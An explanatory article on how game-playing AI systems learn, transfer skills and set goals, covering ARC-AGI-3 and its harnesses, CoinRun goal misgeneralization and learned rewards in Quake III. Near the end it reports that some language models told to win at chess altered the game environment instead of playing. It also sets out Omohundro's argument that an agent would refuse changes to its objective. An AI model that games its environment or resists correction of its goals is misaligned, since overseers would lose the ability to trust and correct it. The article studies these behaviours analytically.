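They then compared the methods in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. After training, the Qwen model used an average of 2.66 methods per question, down from 3.24. In 12.7% of its answers, it used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to that question. Some of these methods may not have been new, because a method that the base model uses 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

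A decisive control for SPIRAL would train two copies of the same base model by self-play, with the same games, prompts and number of updates. Both copies would lose for an illegal or unreadable move. In games that finished properly, one copy would be trained on the real result and the other on a coin toss. Both could learn to complete games in the right format, but only the first would learn from how well it played. If the coin-toss copy did nearly as well on the mathematics tests, the objection would be right.

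Researchers should repeat this with models from several families. A clear difference would show that the model learns something useful from winning, but it could still be learning to choose better among skills it already has. Testing the original model with 1,024 attempts per question would help show whether it already had those skills.

### Transfer between strategic games

Even if SPIRAL improves a model's mathematical reasoning, this is weak evidence about strategy, because a mathematics problem has no opponent who reacts to the solver's plans or hides information. SPIRAL's new games involve other players, but the model still receives the rules and the goal.

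*Strategy, Not Payoffs* (Caiata, Pulyassary and colleagues, July 2026) directly tested transfer between strategic games, using 15 games in which two players choose at the same time and a table gives the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player does better by defecting no matter what the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

The researchers fine-tuned 49 small language models on each game separately, with 20,000 examples of equilibrium moves. They left out the games' names and gave the actions random letters, so the models could not simply memorise an answer. They then measured how far each model's choices were from equilibrium in the other games:

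transfer = ln((error before + 0.003) / (error after + 0.003))

Halving an error of 0.10 gives a score of 0.66. A negative score means that the training did harm.

The combination of training game and test game explained 77.1% of the variance in transfer between strategic games. Overall differences between models explained only 2.8%, and the remaining 20.1% came from models responding differently to particular combinations.

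Two features of the games helped to predict it: how much randomness the equilibrium requires, and how much the best move depends on what the opponent does. Predictions from these features worked even for games that Caiata and colleagues had left out of the fitting, while predictions from the raw payoffs did not.

The exception is Harmony, a game in which cooperating is always better. It has the same two features as the prisoner's dilemma, but there was no meaningful transfer between the two games. A model that had learned to pick the action with the better outcome whatever the opponent does would play both games correctly, so the models had evidently learned something narrower.

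Some of the positive transfer may not involve much strategy either. When a game had several equilibria, the researchers chose the one that involves randomising. In Pure Coordination, where both players want their choices to match, this means choosing each action half the time whatever the payoffs are, so a model can learn it without reading them. Two players who follow this strategy fail to coordinate half the time. Yet Pure Coordination was among the three games that most improved results elsewhere.

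The way the study measures error may explain this. In a two-action game, a model that always splits its choices evenly has an error of at most 0.25, while one that confidently picks the wrong action can have an error of 1. Learning to split its choices more evenly can therefore bring a model closer to equilibrium in many games without teaching it to think about an opponent.

All 49 models had 3 billion parameters or fewer and learned by imitating correct moves. Larger models that learn by self-play might pick up more general rules, and testing SPIRAL's models on the prisoner's dilemma and Harmony would be an easy way to find out.

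## ARC-AGI-3: games that state neither their rules nor their goal

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 short video games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of general intelligence for AI, released it in March 2026. The player has to discover what the controls do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. The XLand agents and AdA, by contrast, always received their goal, and AdA had to work out only some of the rules.

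When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best AI model scored 0.50%. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one set of supporting software and 99.9% with another, so any explanation of the progress has to include that software as well as the models.

### One game, level by level

In the public game LS20, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has four arrow keys. The games contain no words or numbers. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers also left out recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go".

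*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes an early version of LS20, in which the levels build on each other.

| Level | What the player has to discover |
|---|---|
| 1 | One object changes the shape of a key, and the right shape opens the exit |
| 2 | Some objects refill the supply of steps |
| 3 | The key has a colour as well as a shape |
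| 8 | The player now sees only part of the level |

The names "key" and "exit" come from the researchers. A first-time player sees only coloured shapes and has to guess that one is worth reaching.

A bar shows how many steps are left, and the level restarts when they run out. The only sign of success is that the next level appears. Players therefore can't confirm a guess about the goal until they finish level 1, so the designers made the first level of each game easy. Someone pressing keys at random has a 1 in 355 chance of completing the first level of the game LS20.

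### What the score measures

The benchmark is meant to test four abilities, which LS20 can illustrate:

- Exploration: pressing keys and touching objects to see what happens.
- Modelling: working out that a certain object changes the key.
- Goal-setting: deciding to aim for the exit.
- Planning and execution: getting there with the right key before the steps run out.

A single score covers all four. It reflects the view of François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills. For each level that an agent completes,

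level score = min(1.15, *h* / *a*)²

where *a* is the agent's number of actions and *h* is the human baseline. Thinking and calculating don't count as actions. To set the baseline, ten members of the public play each game for the first time. The foundation ranks those who finished a level by their number of actions and takes the middle one, or the slower of the middle two.

Later levels carry more weight. Suppose an agent completes three levels of a five-level game.

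| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | Not completed | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The total is 3.03 out of 15, so the agent scores 20.2% for the game. Even with perfect efficiency on the first three levels, it could not have scored more than 6 out of 15, or 40%.

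Because of the squaring, an agent that finishes every level with five times as many actions as the baseline scores only 4%. An agent can therefore make some real progress and still score near zero. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten testers finished each game, not that a typical person would score 100%.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

The official scores come from 55 games that the foundation does not publish.

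| Date | Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Short prompt, no tools | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Official test | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The March figure is from the foundation's revised paper of April, and the July figure is from its results page for Claude Opus 5. Progress was not steady. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, though both came out after the release. Astra's scores appear to be the most recent as of early October 2026.

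A harness is the software that controls what a model sees, what it keeps from earlier moves and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter instead preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the adapter also compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard run.

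OpenAI had already argued that the official setup held its models back. In July, OpenAI wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on these games after solving open problems in mathematics and beating Pokémon FireRed. The two settings were retained reasoning and compaction. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) put Sol's score on the public games at 38.3% with both settings, compared with 13.3% with the official setup.

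ARC Prize objects to harnesses because they can add human intelligence to the score. In its early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The researchers had built their harnesses around three other games, so the help carried over to some new games but not all.

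This objection applies less to the Provider Adapter, which ARC Prize says preserves the model's own work and supplies no strategies for the games. Human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". He must mean the adapter run, because a model that beat the baseline on that many levels would score far more than 62.7%.

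Models still need to be compared on the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including the technology site's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on that harness and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

TNW also reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". That run presumably had little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit may have come from keeping the conversation.

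### What a harness adds, step by step

In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a harness for the 25 public games and measured GPT-5.6 Sol's score as they added the harness's parts.

| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Official setup, with the screen as a grid of numbers | 13.33% |
| The screen as an image | 47.32% |
| More actions and time | 51.66% |
| One continuous conversation, compacted when full | 65.82% |
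| Two files for the model's own notes | 70.05% |
| Every past screen stored, for the model to look up | 94.10% |
| Exact colour values on request | 99.00% |

When Han and colleagues gave the finished harness number grids instead of images, it did about as well, so the jump from numbers to images does not mean that Sol can't read the numbers. A grid takes about 4,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and an image about 308, so the grids in the official setup may have left too little room for earlier moves.

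Most of these parts help the model see and remember. They don't tell it what any game is about, although the prompt encourages it to build and revise an account of how the game works. Sol was evidently much better at working out rules and goals than its official score reflected.

But the public games are easier than the private ones, and developers can study them. With the official setup, Claude Opus 5 scored 40.68% on the public games, about ten percentage points higher than on the private ones. ARC Prize doesn't accept public scores as evidence of progress.

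### Completing a level without understanding it

Rudakov and colleagues' program kept a map of every screen it had reached and every action it had tried there. It went to the nearest screen with an untried action and tried the objects that looked most like buttons first. The program contained no language model and did not learn. In runs of up to eight hours, it completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels in the six games of the 2025 preview.

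In a shorter comparison on the three private preview games, the map-making program completed ten levels, random play completed six, and a system that combined GPT-4.1 with programming completed five.

An agent can therefore finish a level without any idea of the goal, but the efficiency score gives almost no credit for blind search. A program that takes 2,000 actions where a person takes 20 scores 0.01% for the level. Astra usually needed fewer actions than the human baseline, so it cannot have got its score by trying everything.

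A model that scores well may have practised on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in tests on the previous version of the benchmark, a Gemini model used the correct number for each colour although the prompt didn't say which number stood for which colour. This suggests that the older puzzles were well represented in its training. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 differ from the public ones to make such preparation harder, but readers can't tell from a score how many similar games a model has played.

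### Can a model build its own harness?

People designed the harnesses that reach 100% on the public games. Lehmann and Vahdati tested whether models could design harnesses themselves. Each model wrote a harness, played five games with it, studied the records and revised the code twice. The researchers tested every version on 20 other games and repeated the process three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort.

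Some of the 27 harnesses scored almost nothing and others came close to the maximum, so some models can do the engineering. Learning from experience was less reliable. The two revisions raised the average score by 8.42 points on the five practice games but by only 2.80 on the others (95% confidence interval −1.44 to 7.35). The models never chose to keep an earlier version, even when the revision was worse.

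This test covered only two revisions, and a longer process might do better. But it suggests human engineers still contributed a good deal to the best results on the public games.

### How people and models explore

Action counts can't show what a player was thinking. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked people to talk while they played the public games. They collected 144 successful playthroughs from 64 people and compared them with published records from language models, including 119 successful runs with harnesses.

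Both people and models relied on what they already knew. One person took an object for a teleport pipe from the Mario games, then saw that it wasn't. A model compared a different game to peg solitaire. ARC-AGI-3 was meant to require only basic ideas such as objects, geometry and physics, but knowing other games evidently helps players make useful guesses.

People and models differed most clearly in how they looked for information. In both groups, about half of the actions taken to gather information tested a specific idea. Another 40.6% of people's information-gathering actions explored something unfamiliar without a particular idea in mind, compared with 10.7% of the models'. When the goal of a level was unclear, the models had guesses about what it was on 79 of 83 occasions, while people had them on 36 of 57.

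The models may not form guesses sooner than people do. They write their reasoning down, whereas people leave much of theirs unsaid, and Liu and colleagues used another language model for most of the classification. The study also left out unsuccessful human attempts, so it can't show what separates players who find the goal from those who don't.

### Witness: training on hidden rules

The SPIRAL models were told the rules of the games they practised. Witness, a set of puzzles from September 2026, lets researchers train a model to discover rules and then test it on different rules. In each puzzle, the player draws a path across a grid from a start to a finish, and hidden rules determine which paths are valid (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *WITNESS*). The player therefore knows the goal, and when a path is rejected, the player sees which cells broke a rule.

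The puzzles are hard for current models. With the same harness and no programming tools, Claude Fable 5, the best of 18 models, completed 24% of the levels in the private test, and GPT-6 Astra completed 23%. Members of the research team who didn't know the rules had completed every level. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 does not seem to extend to unfamiliar puzzles in general, although this harness differs from the Provider Adapter.

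Ning and colleagues also gave models a written statement of the rules, to separate the ability to find the rules from the ability to use them. They scored models on the first five levels of each game, using a formula close to ARC-AGI-3's.

| Extra information | Claude Opus 5 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9 | 8.0 |
| General advice of the same length | 63.6 | 9.1 |
| The actual rules | 97.8 | 10.1 |

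Opus 5 could solve nearly everything when given the rules, so its main difficulty was discovering them. The smaller Qwen model had trouble even when given the rules. A similar experiment with ARC-AGI-3 could give some copies of a model only the goal and others only the rules, to show how much of the difficulty lies in finding the goal.

The researchers then trained the Qwen model by reinforcement learning on 22 other puzzle games, with a reward of 1 for each completed level and a small penalty for each request to the model. On the 17 private games, whose rules did not appear in training, its score rose from 2.1 to 5.4, and it completed 122 of 1,700 levels, up from 67. A smaller model with 9 billion parameters did not improve.

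The trained 27-billion-parameter model also did better on four outside tests of working out rules, by an average of 4.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 6.2). The gains were clearest in deciphering invented codes (4.8 points) and in choosing experiments that rule out wrong hypotheses (2.3 points). These tasks have no boards or paths, so this is some evidence for a transferable habit of reasoning. But Ning and colleagues compared the model only with its untrained version. Comparing it with a copy trained on the same puzzles with the rules stated would show whether the gains came from discovering the rules.

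Supporting software makes a big difference here too. Opus 5's score on the private games rose from 30.6 to 68.1 with a harness that let it write programs. The score fell to 4.4 when Ning and colleagues counted only levels where the model had produced the winning moves without code. In most of the credited solutions, a program searched for a path or generated one, which may or may not require understanding the rule.

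### Learn2Play Bench: the same rules in a new setting

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a player who has discovered a rule can use it when the surroundings change. Its 20 text games state the goal but hide the rules, some of which defy common sense. In one game, players get promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, and working hard doesn't help. Agents play each game several times and can use what they remember, but their network weights stay the same.

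In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts while the rules stay the same. The researchers compared these games with versions in which nothing changes. The table shows the average rise in score per attempt, in points, for some of the models.

| Model | Same setting each time | New setting each time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
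| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |

Sonnet 5 improved fastest when nothing changed, but less than half as fast when the setting changed. Some of the apparent learning was probably memory of particular answers. Li and colleagues found agents that kept choosing the same menu position after the menu had changed. In the promotion game, Opus 5 applied a rule from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch.

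Peak scores averaged 84.3 for the best human player of each game and 81.8 for the best agent. This comparison favours people because the human figure uses only the best of 21 to 30 participants in each game. People were less consistent than agents but more adventurous. After a worse attempt, the three best players set a new personal best on their next try 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents.

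### Finding a goal and choosing one

*ARC-AGI-3* describes goal-setting as identifying desirable future states without instructions, and says the agent relies partly on "its own intrinsic drive". But the official prompt tells the model, "Your goal is to win," so the model has a goal from the beginning. It isn't told the condition for winning, which a designer has already written into the game's code.

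Finding the win condition is an achievement, and most of the programs described so far never had to do it. But there is still a right answer, and players know they have found it when the game moves on to the next level. Players also choose smaller goals along the way, such as refilling their steps in LS20 before heading for the exit, but these are good choices only if they help the player win.

Choosing a goal differs from discovering one because there is no correct answer to find. A player of LS20 might decide that changing the key's shape is more interesting than leaving the room. The benchmark would score this player zero and cannot distinguish them from a player who failed to find the exit. Systems that generate their own goals therefore need a different kind of test.

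Something like this happened with the human testers. The foundation paid them at least $115 a session, plus $5 for each game they solved. A few rushed through the games and abandoned the difficult ones to try more of the easy ones. The foundation thought they had misunderstood the incentives and excluded their sessions from the analysis, but they may have understood the incentives and been trying to earn more.

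## The Quake III agent and CoinRun: whether a player can set or change its objective

People say that a player "sets its own goals" when they mean quite different things. A chess player can do all of them.

| What the player does | Chess example | What decides success |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses a subgoal | Decides to win a pawn | Winning the game |
| Learns an internal reward | Comes to enjoy capturing pieces, which usually helps to win | Winning the game |
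| Sets its own tasks | Practises rook endgames | Becoming a stronger player |
| Revises the outer objective | Decides to play for beautiful games and accept more losses | Whatever the player now cares about |

Game-playing programs already choose subgoals, learn internal rewards and set themselves tasks, but in each system below, the designers chose the score that training ultimately optimized. A program can also end up pursuing something other than that score without anyone intending it.

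### A capture-the-flag agent with its own reward

DeepMind's FTW agent (short for "For The Win") plays capture the flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) described it in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, and *Science* published the work in 2019. A team scores when a player takes the flag from the opponents' base and brings it to the team's own base while the team's own flag is there. Players can tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and return to their base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

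The agent sees the screen and makes 4,500 decisions in each game, but the game has only one result. An agent trained on that result alone learned nothing. The usual remedy is to give points for useful events during the game. Quake's own points system gives a player six points for capturing a flag, one for picking it up and two for tagging an opponent carrying a flag. FTW instead learns how much each event should be worth.

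There are 13 kinds of event, and each agent has a weight for each one. Training has two levels, with a separate objective for each:

inner objective = average of Σ γᵗ *w*(*ρ*ₜ)

outer objective = probability that the agent's team wins

Here *ρ*ₜ is the event at step *t*, *w*(*ρ*ₜ) is the agent's weight for it, and *γ* is 0.99, so later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's network to increase the inner objective. A slower process adjusts the weights to increase the outer one:

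1. Thirty agents start with different random weights.
2. They play two against two on changing maps, usually with others of similar strength, and each learns from its own internal reward.
3. From time to time, the training program compares an agent with another from the group. If the agent is clearly weaker, it receives a copy of the stronger agent's network and weights.
4. Each copied weight has a 5% chance of going up or down by 20%. The agent then plays at least 1,000 games before its weights can change again.

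Suppose that two agents have the following weights and results, and that their teammates never score.

| Event | Agent A's weight | Times | Agent B's weight | Times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the flag | 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Captures the flag | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Opponents capture a flag | −0.5 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

Ignoring *γ*, both agents have an internal reward of 11.5, but A has lost 3–1 and B has won 3–1. If this keeps happening, A will receive a copy of B's network and weights, however high A's internal reward is.

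Early in training, the agents had a large weight for picking up the opponents' flag. Over 450,000 games, this weight fell, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for conceding a capture roughly doubled. The agents also defended their own base more towards the end of training.

In *Capture the Flag*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) write that learned rewards allow agents "to generate their own internal goals". This description is generous, because the designers listed the 13 events and decided which were good and which were bad. Capturing a flag started with a positive weight and being tagged with a negative one. A 20% change can't reverse a weight's sign, so no agent could have come to value being tagged. The agents didn't choose their weights either. An outside selection process changed them and evaluated every change by whether the team won.

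The agents seem to choose subgoals. They often waited in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Waiting isn't rewarded by any of the 13 events and is useful only because it leads to a capture. The researchers found this behaviour by having a program group two-second clips of play, so they know what the agents did but not whether the network represents anything like a plan.

### How well the Quake III agent played

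Jaderberg and colleagues trained two groups of agents in the same way, except that one used learned weights and the other used Quake's standard points. They then tested pairs of agents at collecting flags without opponents. The pairs trained on standard points averaged 14 flags a match, and those with learned weights averaged 23. The full FTW agent, whose network also has a slower part for keeping track of longer stretches of play, averaged 37. This test measures cooperation and navigation, but not tagging or defence.

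In a tournament with 40 experienced players, teams of two humans captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. The agents reacted faster and tagged more accurately (80% of attempts, compared with 48% for humans), but these were not their only advantages. Even when Jaderberg and colleagues later trained agents with a delay of 267 milliseconds, similar to human reaction times, strong human players won only 21% of games against them.

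Two professional games testers then looked for weaknesses. On a single unfamiliar map, they learned to win consistently after six hours by sketching the agents' usual routes and avoiding them. Like KataGo, the agents did not adapt to people who had studied them. But they were much harder to exploit when the map changed every game, as it had in training, and the testers won only 25% of those games.

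### The agent that ran past the coin

The Quake III agents' internal rewards are easy to inspect because the program stores them in a table. Most trained networks have no such table, so researchers have to infer the learned goal from behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did this with CoinRun, the game in which a character runs through a level to reach a coin.

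Researchers trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated CoinRun levels, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin at the right-hand end. They then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that fell into the first pit would also miss the coin, but only because it lacked skill.

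The reward itself was correct. The difficulty is that two rewards fit the training levels equally well:

*R* = 10 for reaching the coin

*R*′ = 10 for reaching the right-hand end

In training, the two rewards were always given together. If the designers had used *R*′ instead, every update to the network would have been the same, and so would the final agent. More practice on the same kind of level therefore could not have taught the agent which goal was intended. Which goal it learns depends on which is easier for the network to learn, and running right doesn't require recognising a coin.

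Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. They tested the trained agent on 50,000 levels with misplaced coins and compared it with a program that moves and jumps to the right at random. They also tested two versions of their own method, ACE.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.1% |
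| ACE, pursuing two possible goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.7% |

The standard agent's 59% is weak evidence that it sought the coin, because the coin is often on the way to the end of the level. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent beat the random program only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. The coin may still have had a slight influence, because Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed it less often than an agent that could not see it would have.

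ACE explores some of the new levels without receiving any reward and works out two goals that fit its earlier experience: getting the coin and reaching the end. A person can then look at a picture of each and pick the one the designers meant, which the agent could not do itself. The researchers' company owns the method and has not made its details public. The ACE agent also trained on levels with misplaced coins, using its own estimate of the reward, so extra practice may explain some of its advantage.

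More varied training is a simpler solution. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents learned to find coins anywhere if the coins in training were spread over the last fifth of each level.

However, the designers have to notice the ambiguity first, and a little variety is not always enough. In a maze game with cheese near the top right corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear over quite a large area. In another maze, the agent learned to go to a yellow line, but the training reward did not distinguish between colour and shape. When given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

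### When a subgoal becomes the goal

Langosco and colleagues also built a maze game with keys and chests. Each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a sensible subgoal. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

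Designers can make the same mistake when they write a reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. For example, Quake's standard scoring gives a player a point for picking up a flag, even if the player never gets it home.

Different parts of a network can also learn different objectives. The CoinRun agent has both a policy and a value function. Its value estimate was highest near the wall at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. To test whether the policy also aimed for the wall, the researchers made a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent should have stopped there if its objective had been to be at the wall, but it ran straight through all 114 times it reached it. The policy had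 apparently learned to move right, while the value function had learned to favour the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

### Agents that set themselves tasks

A program can also choose what to practise. Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2017, called asymmetric self-play. An agent plays two roles, Alice and Bob. Alice does something, such as switching off a light, and Bob then has to undo it or do the same thing himself. If they take *t*(Alice) and *t*(Bob) steps, their rewards are:

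Alice's reward = *γ* × max(0, *t*(Bob) − *t*(Alice))

Bob's reward = −*γ* × *t*(Bob)

In these formulas, *γ* is a scaling factor. If Alice takes 5 steps and Bob takes 20, Alice gets 15*γ*. Once Bob can also do the task in 5 steps, she gets nothing and has to find a new task to earn a reward. Her own steps reduce her reward, so she does best with short tasks that Bob still finds difficult. The tasks are usually possible, because Alice has just done them.

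Cédric Colas and colleagues have developed agents that choose goals according to how fast they are learning. In their CURIOUS system, presented in 2019, a simulated robot arm can practise several kinds of task, such as reaching, pushing and stacking. The system tracks how much the success rate at each kind has recently changed, and picks kind *i* with probability

*P*(*i*) = *ε* / *N* + (1 − *ε*) × |change in *i*| / Σ |change in *j*|

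*N* is the number of kinds of task, and *ε* is the share of choices made at random. If there are four kinds, *ε* is 0.4, and the success rates have changed by 0.15, 0.05, 0 and 0, the probabilities are 55%, 25%, 10% and 10%. A task that is impossible or already mastered gets little practice because its success rate stays the same. A skill that is getting worse gets more practice because the formula counts a drop in success rate the same as a rise.

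A later system by the same group, IMAGINE, can go beyond a fixed list of goals by combining words from descriptions it has been given. For example, after learning about growing animals, it could set itself the goal of growing a plant. At first it often tried to grow the plant with food, which works for animals, but with practice it learned to bring water.

### Absolute Zero: a model that writes its own problems

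*Absolute Zero* (2025) applies the idea to language models. The model writes programming problems and then solves them, so it needs no problems written by people. There are three kinds. Take a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates:

- Deduction gives the program and an input, such as 3, 1, 3, and asks for the output.
- Abduction gives the program and the output, 1, 3, and asks for an input that would produce it.
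- Induction gives some inputs and outputs with a short description, and asks for the program.

To write a deduction or abduction problem, the model looks at earlier examples and proposes a new program and input. A computer runs the program to check that it works, is safe and always gives the same output. For an induction problem, the model takes a program it already has and writes new inputs and a description. Valid problems go into a store, which supplies examples for the next round.

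The model earns a reward for solving a problem and another for writing a useful one. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the second reward is

reward = 1 − *s* if *s* is above zero, and 0 otherwise

If the model attempts a problem eight times, the problem scores 0.875 for one success, 0.5 for four, and 0 for none or eight. The formula therefore gives the highest scores to problems that the model can only just solve, much as XLand's generator selected for tasks that an agent could do but not well.

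The model chooses which problems to write, but not the formula that scores them. The formula doesn't account for why a problem is hard, so a tedious calculation that the model usually gets wrong scores as high as a problem that teaches it a new idea. The researchers also chose programming as the subject, because a computer can check the answers.

The tasks for Alice, CURIOUS and Absolute Zero change as the agents learn, but people wrote the rule for rating those tasks, and the agents cannot change it.

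### A learning algorithm that a program discovered

Reinforcement learning algorithms normally depend on a formula that people designed, such as AlphaZero's loss. In *disco rl*, published in *Nature*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe how DeepMind had a program discover its own. They replaced the formula with a second neural network, the meta-network, which takes an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change.

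Many agents, each in its own game, learn by the rule that the meta-network defines. The meta-network starts out random, so at first the agents learn nothing useful. The system then measures how well they perform and adjusts the meta-network in the direction that would have improved their performance. After many rounds, the resulting rule can train new agents from scratch.

The agents also make some predictions that have no assigned meaning, and the meta-network learns how to use them. Some of these turned out to predict large rewards, and others to predict how varied the agent's later choices would be.

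The first discovered rule, Disco57, came from 57 Atari games. On those games it scored 13.86, higher than earlier rules designed by people, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). The score is the average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where 1 is the level of a human tester. Disco57 also performed well in games that had played no part in its discovery, including the complicated dungeon game NetHack, and those results are better evidence that the rule is general. Disco103, discovered with a wider range of games, was stronger still.

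Only the algorithm carries over to a new game, since each agent starts with an untrained network. The games still supply the rewards, and the system rates a rule by how well its agents score. The process could discover a better way to earn points at Pac-Man, but it couldn't discover that the points aren't worth earning. A better rule also wouldn't settle whether the reward in CoinRun is for getting the coin or reaching the end of the level, because the agent would still do both at once. A different rule might, however, make the agent more likely to learn one than the other.

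### Would an agent change its own objective?

A player can find an unexpected way to win without changing its objective. Some language models told to win at chess have altered the game's environment instead of playing, but their aim was still to win.

To revise its objective, an agent would need some standard for judging the revision. A well-known argument, which Steve Omohundro set out in 2008, is that it would use the objective it already has, and would therefore usually refuse. If *U* is its present objective and *V* is the proposed one, it switches only if

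average *U* after switching to *V* > average *U* after keeping *U*

Suppose an agent wants only coins and could rewrite itself to want gems instead. It expects to collect 100 coins if it keeps its objective, or five coins and 200 gems if it switches. It judges both outcomes by its current objective, so it compares 100 coins with five and doesn't switch. The gems don't count, although it would want them after the change. Similarly, a parent would refuse a pill that made them happy but indifferent to their children, even if they knew they would never regret taking it.

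The argument depends on which objective the agent uses to judge the future. Tom Everitt and colleagues showed mathematically in 2016 that an agent has a reason to switch to a very easily satisfied objective if it rates each possible future by the objective it would have in that future. It has no such reason if it uses its present objective and correctly predicts the effects of a change.

Even then, the coin collector should accept an offer of 150 coins to become a gem collector, because it expects 155 coins from switching. And if an assistant's objective is to do what its user wants, it will behave differently when the user changes their mind, even though its objective stays the same.

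People revise their goals, and often think they were right to. This may not be a counterexample, because people have many conflicting goals. Someone who gives up a career to look after a relative is judging one goal by another. The argument is strongest for an agent with a single, consistent objective, and it is unclear whether a trained network would have one.

None of the game-playing programs described here can make the choice. AlphaZero has no move that would change how it is trained. The Quake III agents' weights changed, but the agents could not propose or prevent a change. The argument applies only to an agent that represents its objective, can predict what a change would do, and can influence whether it happens.

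### Reward as something that shapes behaviour

The objective such an agent would protect may not be its reward. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce reward optimizers. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. For example, a reward optimizer that is rewarded for eating pizza would take the reward and skip the pizza.

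His reason is that reward strengthens or weakens behaviour during training. The network need not have any concept of reward, just as MENACE has no concept of beads. When training ends and the rewards stop, the agent keeps behaving in the ways that training strengthened.

CoinRun fits this view well. The reward had strengthened a habit of running right, so when the coin moved, the agent kept running right and passed the only thing in the level that could earn it a reward. But one small network's failure to learn the connection between coins and reward doesn't show that a more capable system would fail too. A system that understands how its training works could in principle come to aim at the reward itself.

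Turner later added a note limiting the claim to methods that adjust the policy directly and do not plan with a model of the world. The CoinRun agent was trained with a method of this kind. MuZero instead plans by searching for moves with high predicted rewards, so predicted reward is much closer to being its target. But it learns to predict rewards through training. If it had learned CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level, it might well predict a reward there and search for a way to reach it.

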